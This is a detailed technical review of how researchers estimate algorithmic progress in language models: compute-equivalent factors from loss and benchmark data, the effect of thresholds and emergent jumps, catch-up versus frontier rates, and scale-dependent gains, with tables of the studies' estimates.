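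C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's score on the capability index and F is its training compute. The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate measures how much compute the final training run needs to reach a fixed value of C.

Only the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data to estimate k. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Given k, b for any other model is the capability that its compute doesn't explain. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding those known to be distilled from stronger models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

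To turn this into a compute factor, Ho and colleagues calculated how much extra compute would have added the same 0.297:

compute factor = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The study's main estimate equates a year of better algorithms and data with a 6-fold increase in compute. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and better algorithms and data account for about 0.3 of that, a little over half. The remaining 0.25 would take about 4.5 times as much compute each year.

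They also followed the models with the highest b at each date, which they call the frontier of algorithmic quality. These models have the most capability for their compute but aren't necessarily the most capable overall. The rate for these models is higher, at about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This approach is closer to Scher's, because both follow unusually efficient models.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope k. If extra compute adds little capability, more of the improvement must come from better algorithms, and each unit of improvement also corresponds to more compute. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 have slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which give 5 and 4 times a year for the most capable models. LLaMA 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 is so different and were more suspicious of its result, but they had no strong reason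 to exclude it. All three families come from Meta, so even the average might not apply to other developers.

The appendix has several other ways of doing the calculation:

| How compute's benefit was estimated | Models followed over time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Within three LLaMA families | Most capable | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Within three LLaMA families | Most capable for their compute | 9 (range 3–40) |
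| Within four families, distilled models included | Most capable | 5 |
| Across all models, ignoring release date | Most capable | 2.7 (95% interval 1.1–6.5) |
| Across all models, ignoring release date | Most capable for their compute | 3.5 (95% interval 2.6–4.8) |
| Across all models, fitted together with release date | All models | 20 (95% interval 7–40) |
| Not estimated; least compute within a capability band | Record-setters | 10 (range 2–400) |

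The estimates of 2.7 and 3.5 are probably too low. Later models tend to use more compute, so fitting one line through all the models attributes some of the benefit of better algorithms to compute. The slope of that line is 0.22, higher than in any of the families. Adding release date to the regression avoids this error and raises the estimate to 20 times a year, but compute and release date are so closely correlated that the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

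The last row of the table is essentially Scher's method with a different index. Ho and colleagues grouped models into bands 0.3 units wide on that index and measured how fast the lowest compute in each band fell. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300 times a year, while the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10. They also warn against extrapolating from short gaps between models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that monthly drop over a year would imply progress of 5¹², or about 240 million, times a year.

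For these reasons, Ho and colleagues consider the direct method less reliable and put it in an appendix. Scher objected that it uses more models than the main method, whose crucial slope comes from only 12 models. That's fair, but more models don't help much if the result changes thirtyfold when the band moves by a tenth of a unit. The main method's estimate of 6 times a year looks more stable mostly because it averages differing results from three families.

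### Counting parameters instead of training compute

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how many parameters a model needs for a given benchmark performance. They trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how loss on benchmark answers depends on model size and data. They then used larger models to work out how benchmark scores depend on that loss.

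Running the two steps in reverse on a model's score gives the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it if trained on a trillion tokens. Dividing that number by the model's actual number of parameters gives its "capability density". A model with 4 billion parameters that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a 12-fold increase per year. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while some models from 2024 reached about 3.

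This figure doesn't measure savings in training compute, which depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more and better training data, noting that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A model that matched Llama 1's performance with a tenth of the parameters would have ten times the density, but training it on 15 trillion tokens would take slightly more compute than training Llama 1 did.

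Density is more informative about the cost of running a model, since a model with fewer parameters needs less computation per token. Even for running costs, the trend depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the Densing Law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about a tenth of that, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much better at reasoning benchmarks, but they don't seem to store more facts per parameter.

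### Counting the price of running the model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how much it costs to run models through three benchmarks, which test graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, taking past prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025.

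The main analysis includes a model only if no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. A regression estimates how the price of a fixed score changes over time. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold on mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval of 0.7 to 32 includes 1, which would mean no progress.

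Part of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. The price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Hardware also gets about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. Adjusting for this leaves 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which gives the estimate of about 3 times a year for algorithmic progress.

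That estimate applies only to the models that offered the best value when they came out. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted figure is 0.85 for science, which would mean no progress, and 1.9 for mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers optimise many models for goals other than value, such as speed. The rate of progress also depends on the score being reached. Before any adjustment, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

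The price of running a model can change independently of its training compute, and can even fall as training compute rises. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which uses more training compute but makes a given score cheaper to reach, because small models are cheaper to run. Letting a finished model reason for longer raises the price of running it without changing its training compute.

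Estimates of price declines also differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to measuring the cost of the whole benchmark run, because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. They also studied a later period and many more models.

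### How much the assumptions matter

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's Ho reviews most of these estimates and divides the methods into two groups. "Lines on a graph" methods, such as Scher's, assume little about how compute and capability are related, but each line usually depends on a handful of models. "Fancy statistics" methods fit a formula to more of the data, but their estimates can be far off if the formula is wrong. Across the reviewed studies, the error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

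Ho warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. The clearest example is Whitfill's ninefold correction to the loss-based growth rate for selection bias. Benchmark-based regressions that pool different developers can have the same bias. The main method in the Rosetta Stone study largely avoids it when estimating k, because models in a family share a recipe, but this leaves only 12 models to work with. The study's regressions, which use the same index, give estimates from 2.7 to 20 times a year.

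The studies also all have little data on post-training compute, because developers publish very little about it. Their benchmark scores include the gains from post-training, but their compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it, and no choice of formula can fix this. Ho therefore thinks that none of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training.

Ho still believes in rapid progress mainly because different methods agree, but several of them use Epoch AI's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the datasets were separate. Epoch AI's review also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but scores far higher on MMLU. Based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, the difference implies algorithmic progress of between 2 and 5 times a year.

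The remaining uncertainty is large enough to change the conclusions of studies that rely on these estimates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli simulates whether AI systems that do AI research could produce self-sustaining acceleration without additional compute or human researchers. They never do in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they do in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

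## How can one improvement give different rates on different yardsticks?

Loss-based and benchmark-based estimates could disagree even if they covered the same models. Both express algorithmic progress as the extra compute that would have produced the same improvement. That amount depends on how strongly the chosen measure responds to compute, and benchmark scores respond very unevenly.

### The slope formula

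Ho and colleagues got their estimate of 6 times a year from a formula that separates the effect of compute from everything else. You can apply the same formula to any benchmark score c. With base-10 logarithms, it is

c = k × log₁₀(C) + b(t)

Here C is training compute, k is the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and b(t) is the contribution of everything else in year t. If b rises by Δb in a year, then

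yearly factor = 10^(Δb/k)

The slope k has a huge effect because it is in the exponent. Take a benchmark score that rises by 10 points a year at constant compute:

| Points gained from ten times more compute (k) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 |

Halving the slope squares the factor, so when a score responds weakly to pretraining compute, any other improvement corresponds to a very large factor. If more compute didn't help at all, the factor would be infinite. In the last row, the old methods really would have needed 100 times the compute, but mainly because adding compute raises that score so little.

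A low slope alone doesn't make the estimates disagree, though. Suppose a better training method makes every operation three times as productive. It raises any score by k × log₁₀(3), which is 9.5 points if k is 20 and 2.4 points if k is 5. Dividing the gain by k gives log₁₀(3) in both cases, which corresponds to a factor of 3. The same arithmetic applies to loss, at least over a limited range, so loss also gives a factor of 3.

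The two estimates differ when an improvement helps one measure more, relative to the other, than extra compute would. Suppose a change to the training text also adds 10 points to the benchmark with a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, but doesn't affect the measured loss. Those 10 points are equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute, so the benchmark-based factor rises to 3 × 100 = 300, while the loss-based factor stays at 3.

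Real improvements can have this uneven effect on a smaller scale. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes experiments on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching to a different attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates tokens to earlier ones) lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised the MMLU-Pro score by about 5 points.

On the earlier example loss curve with a floor of 1.5, a fall from 2.5 to 2.48 is equivalent to using about 1.26 times as much compute. MMLU-Pro would give the same factor only if ten times as much compute added 50 points. If it added 20 points, the same improvement would be equivalent to using 1.8 times as much compute. Both slopes are illustrative, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

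### Thresholds on an S-shaped curve

The formula treats k as a constant, but accuracy can't rise by the same number of points forever. It usually starts near chance, climbs steeply and then flattens as it approaches 100%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found this S shape in plots of accuracy against training compute for benchmarks such as HellaSwag. S-shaped curves also fitted the relationship between loss and accuracy well.

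A small fall in loss can therefore greatly raise a model's benchmark score. For example, if models score 12% on a benchmark at a loss of 2.1, 50% at 2.0 and 88% at 1.9, then lowering the loss by about 10%, from 2.1 to 1.9, raises the score by 76 percentage points.

Because the slope varies along the curve, the rate of progress can depend on the target score. Suppose this year's training recipe scores 5 points higher than last year's at every scale:

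| Training compute (FLOP) | Last year's recipe | This year's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 30% | 35% |
| 10²³ | 70% | 75% |
| 10²⁴ | 85% | 90% |
| 10²⁵ | 90% | 95% |

A score of 50% is on the steep part of the curve. Interpolating between the rows, we find that last year's recipe needs about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP to reach it and this year's needs about 2.4 × 10²², so the yearly factor is 1.3. With the same models but a target of 90%, near the ceiling, the compute falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP and the factor is 10.

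Five extra points equal a larger multiple of compute near the ceiling, because adding compute raises the score so little there. If the new recipe had instead made compute three times as productive, the whole curve would have shifted sideways and the factor would have been 3 at every target.

A capability index corrects for some of this. Ho and colleagues assume that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along the same kind of S-shaped curve. They shift and stretch the curve to fit each benchmark and use it to convert scores into capability. On that curve, a point gained at 95% counts for about five times as much capability as a point gained at 50%. The correction's accuracy depends on how closely the assumed curve matches the real one.

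### The AlexNet study

The best-known dispute about thresholds concerns the 44-fold figure for AlexNet mentioned earlier. Hernandez and Brown (2020) obtained it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Their target was AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if any of the model's top five guesses was right.

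"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" counted the operations that open-source versions of later models used in training before they matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, made 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much compute. Over seven years, this 44-fold gain means that the required compute halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

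The result was sensitive to small details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its training had stopped there, the target would have been 0.3 points lower, but the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing how quickly the size of the training steps shrank also raised the measured efficiency of many newer models by a factor of 2 to 4, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

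Epoch AI objected that an easier or harder target would have given a different rate. The underlying paper by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimates the halving time for several targets. These use a stricter measure, which counts only the model's first guess:

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Equivalent yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
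| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000 |

Epoch AI describes this as roughly a tenfold variation, which is true of the halving times, but the yearly factors range from 3 to about 250,000.

Nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure, and the best models trained without additional data scored about 87% at the time. For targets that models had well exceeded, the rate varied by less than a factor of two. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 model ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. The criticism is therefore strongest for targets near the limit of what models can do.

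The choice of threshold also can't fully explain why Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. Even for a target of 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is less than half as long. They suggest that Hernandez and Brown's modern versions of old models may have benefited from later software improvements, which would make the old methods look better than they were.

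Hernandez and Brown anticipated much of the problem with hard targets. They thought scaling up an early game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For a capability that older methods could barely reach, this factor could be astronomical and not very meaningful. In such cases, they recommended plotting performance against compute instead of giving a single number.

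### How well loss predicts benchmark scores

Loss-based and benchmark-based estimates with matching targets can differ only if the relationship between loss and score changes from one model to another. If every model with a loss of 2.0 scores 50%, reaching either target takes the same compute, however steep the S-shaped curve relating loss to score is.

The relationship between loss and benchmark scores changes little among models trained on the same data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had processed.

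In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints (snapshots of models during training) to find which design choices alter the relationship. Changing the training data shifted it substantially. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. Model size and training settings had almost no effect.

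Their evidence is limited because they measured the loss on correct benchmark answers instead of accuracy, which leaves out the step where a smooth improvement in loss can become a jump in accuracy. The models they trained themselves were also small, at around 400 million parameters.

Some changes to the data preserve the relationship between loss and benchmark accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding the training data at different model scales. All the runs fell on a single curve when average benchmark accuracy was plotted against loss. For harder benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, the study also used the loss on correct answers, since models of that size would have scored close to zero.

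A larger change in the content of the data can greatly affect benchmark results. Krajewski and colleagues trained most of their models on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. Another set, trained on C4, a collection of web pages, performed at chance on coding and mathematics benchmarks at training budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. On eight other benchmarks, accuracy rose predictably with compute.

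For the C4 models, the slope k on coding benchmarks was therefore close to zero over that whole range. An estimate based on those benchmarks would count adding code to the training data as an enormous efficiency gain, because no tested amount of compute could replace it. The same change might barely affect loss on ordinary web pages.

The comparison also depends on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another text collection. Both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

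The same study re-examined 46 benchmark tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The rest were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. Loss is probably more informative than that figure suggests, because some trends are hard to see over a narrow range of losses. BoolQ, a reading-comprehension task, showed no visible trend in one set of models but a clearer one in another set with a wider range of losses.

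The choice of text can cause problems even when a developer compares its own training runs. When Yandex ranked runs by loss on held-out training documents, the ranking agreed with the benchmark ranking only 42% of the time, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. With more carefully selected test texts, the agreement was 87–94%. Models trained with different methods can also have similar losses but different benchmark results, as *Nexus* (2026) and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found.

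Predicting larger models' benchmark scores directly from compute may work better than predicting them from loss. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy directly with an average relative error of about 2%. When they first predicted the loss on benchmark answers, and then accuracy from that loss, the errors were 6–7%. Loss tracked accuracy closely in the models they had already trained, so they attribute the larger errors to small mistakes in the first step that grew in the second.

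*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) still uses loss as a guide to capability, but only for experiments that keep the training data fixed. Studies of algorithmic progress usually can't meet that condition, because they compare models from different years and developers, whose training data differ in ways that outsiders can rarely check.

### Does the metric create sudden jumps?

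On some benchmarks, models score near chance over a wide range of scales and then improve abruptly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. The slope k is close to zero before the jump and very high during it, so the slope formula can give very different rates depending on where the models fall. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or only the way a benchmark scores them.

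In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most jumps come from the metric. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If an answer earns credit only when every token is correct, and errors are independent, the accuracy is

accuracy = pⁿ

For a ten-token answer, raising p, the chance of getting each token right, from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises accuracy on the whole answer from 0.6% to 11% and then to 60%. As the model steadily improves at predicting individual tokens, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. These figures are approximate because they treat errors as independent, which they aren't really.

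They tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. More test questions showed that even the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

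Du and colleagues present the main evidence on the other side. In their models, accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Two Chinese benchmarks had about the same threshold. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, a measure that can change smoothly.

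Du and colleagues also point out that RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format like MMLU's, improved steadily from the start. The format alone therefore can't explain the difference, and they suspect that MMLU is harder. A result less favourable to their case is that models were already improving before the threshold on a third metric, the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities. They reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task.

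Chance differences between training runs are another possible explanation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines choices such as a model's starting parameters. On an addition task, the results formed two clusters instead of spreading around a single average. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, so the scoring rule alone hadn't created them.

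Sharp jumps seem uncommon when researchers look at many models together. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, six covering 1,186 models and six harder ones covering 4,569. But pooling models could hide real thresholds if models trained with different recipes reach them at different scales.

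Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case that the metric creates many jumps, but the other results suggest that it doesn't create all of them. The dispute matters most for estimates that use the slope formula, because a different scoring rule changes both k and the yearly gain. Estimates based on the least compute needed to reach a fixed score are less affected, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same models above the target. But they are more affected by luck, since any training runs that succeed only through a favourable seed are the most likely to set records for low compute.

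## Are the studies following the same models at the same scale?

The loss-based and benchmark-based studies mostly cover different models. The data in Ho et al. (2024) end in 2023, and most of the models were trained with less than 10²² FLOP. Most of the benchmark data come from 2023 or later and include models trained with hundreds of times as much compute. Some studies follow the cheapest model at each performance level, while others follow the average model or the most capable ones.

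### Catch-up and frontier progress

The first model to reach a capability level rarely does so efficiently. A developer racing for the lead can make up for mediocre methods with a huge training run. Later developers know that the level is reachable, can copy public methods, and can train on the leading model's outputs (distillation). There are also many of them, and the catch-up rate is based only on the model that reaches the level with the least compute.

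Catch-up isn't necessarily faster than progress at the frontier, though. As in the AlexNet dispute, older methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which would make the efficiency gain at the frontier enormous too.

The table sorts the main estimates by the models they follow. All the figures are yearly factors:

| Fixed result | Cheapest model at a level (catch-up) | Average model | Most capable models |
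|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.7 and 4.1 (Ho and colleagues' 2024 cross-check); 1.6 (NanoGPT speedrun) | 2.8 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | – |
| Benchmarks | 10 (Ho and colleagues, 2025); 16–60 (Scher); 6 and 63 (Mertens and colleagues) | 3.5 (Mertens and colleagues) | 6 (Ho and colleagues, 2025) |

Loss and benchmarks give similar rates for the average model, 2.8x and 3.5x per year respectively. The estimates of 10x and above are all catch-up rates, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing the average model in one study with the record-setting models in another.

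Loss-based catch-up rates are also low, so catch-up can't be the whole explanation. Even the faster rate from the 2024 cross-check is about a quarter of Scher's lower figure. That check covers older models, and the speedrun holds the training data fixed, so neither rules out faster catch-up in loss since 2023. Still, rapid catch-up seems to depend partly on improvements that raise benchmark scores more than they lower loss.

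### Testing old methods against new ones

Model size also matters, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the most direct evidence. Its researchers tried to reproduce the 2024 study's 22,000-fold efficiency gain by training models with old and new methods. They used the same web text and tokenizer for all the models, so better data could not contribute.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older alternative. The baseline was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach:

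| Change | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the model's internal values before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation functions | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm instead of layer norm) | 1.09 |
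| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | Under 1.05 |

These gains are modest, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The experiments also included a "retro" transformer with an older normalisation method, position encoding, activation function and training schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. For the whole move from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

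One possible reason is that components work best with others of their own era. The researchers give the analogy of a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The measured gains come from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7 for the first comparison and 5.9 for the second.

The experiments left out several improvements, so the researchers took rough estimates of their effects from other work: about 3-fold for better data, about 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, and about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76-fold at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

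### Gains that grow with compute

The missing gain could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. To look for such innovations, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a loss curve to each design.

A compute factor is the same at every scale only if both methods benefit equally from extra compute. Suppose the old method needs compute C₁ and the new one needs C₂ to reach the same loss:

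E + a₁C₁^(−γ₁) = E + a₂C₂^(−γ₂)

If the exponents γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, the floor E cancels and C₁/C₂ is a constant. Otherwise,

C₁/C₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/γ₁) × C₂^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

The compute factor now depends on C₂, the size of the new training run. If the new method has the larger exponent, its advantage grows without limit as compute rises, as long as the fitted curves hold.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold for a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These figures come from the paper's revised version and are slightly higher than those in Epoch AI's account. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

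How many times more efficient a transformer is than an LSTM therefore depends on the scale or target loss at which they are compared. The retro transformer, by contrast, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. The four newer components seem to help by roughly the same factor at every scale tested, and so does the AdamW optimiser.

The balance between model size and data also matters more at large scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla law of 2022 instead recommended increasing parameters and training data about equally. The two rules prescribe similar models at small scale, but at large scale the Kaplan rule leads to models trained on far too little data. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies that switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla law reduces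 the compute needed by almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and by a factor of about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

The researchers then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
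| Mixture-of-experts and newer transformer components | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so progress was far from a steady stream of small inventions. The total gain averages about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would imply for hardware over ten years.

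The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the small-scale results. The largest transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total relies on extrapolating over a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning might also improve LSTM scaling, which researchers have studied much less than transformer scaling. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

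The conclusion that a few changes matter most is more reliable than the estimate of the total, and the experiments may understate how much progress depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both are well above the constant factor of 2 in the table.

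Other improvements may fade with scale. Forethought also describes a study in which filtering low-quality text out of the training data helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute, not filtering worked best.

### Measuring from a fixed or moving reference

When a method's advantage grows with scale, algorithmic progress can look steady even if nobody invents anything. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows every year because training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero.

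The figure of zero depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being constant, which the studies Forethought cites contradict. But the general problem remains, and Epoch AI also thinks much of the measured efficiency gain might come from scaling up a handful of innovations.

The estimated rate is much lower when compute is held fixed. Using the first version of the results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 (3.3× per year) if the reference scale rises with actual training runs, but about every 13 months (1.9× per year) if the scale is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at the fixed scale still comes from replacing LSTMs.

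Scale dependence therefore widens the gap between loss-based and benchmark-based estimates. Correcting for it lowers the loss-based rate, because that rate includes the move from LSTMs to transformers during a period of rapidly growing compute. The correction changes the benchmark-based rates much less, because nearly all the language models in those studies are already transformers. Catch-up studies also rely on smaller training runs that match an earlier score, where methods that mainly help large runs are less useful.

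Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how the choice of scale affects the estimate. In the example, a new method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and training runs grow from the smaller scale to the larger over five years. A study at the larger scale would report a 4-fold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year, while a study of the same method at the smaller scale would report a 1.1-fold gain, or about 1.02-fold a year.

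Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress without more hardware. In that scenario, training compute would stay nearly constant, so the relevant gain is the one at the old scale. Forecasts that use the larger number would overestimate what better algorithms could achieve on their own.

Even so, Davidson thinks the effect is small for measurements that AI companies make internally, because they probably compare their methods every few months. A second made-up example shows why. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. There are two ways to calculate the gain:

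- The company estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Dividing by the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP it actually used gives a factor of about 3.3.
- The company applies its 2026 methods to a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP and estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. This gives a factor of 2.5.

Growth in compute since 2025 inflates the first factor, but compute only tripled, so the two results are fairly close. Compute grows even less between more frequent comparisons. In the earlier example, the method's advantage increases about 3.6-fold as compute grows 100,000-fold. If the advantage rises by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, three months of compute growth at 4.1-fold a year raises it by only about 4%.

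Frequent comparisons also keep the baseline recent. Once both the old and new recipes include a method, its growing advantage over an abandoned design no longer counts as progress. This is a good argument about how companies could measure progress, but Davidson is guessing about how they actually do it and asks them to publish the relevant data. The argument also doesn't fix public estimates that compare models many years apart.

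Scale can also affect which methods researchers discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, algorithmic progress itself would slow when compute stops growing.

### Training compute at the frontier in 2026

The leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that people generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.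 *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training.

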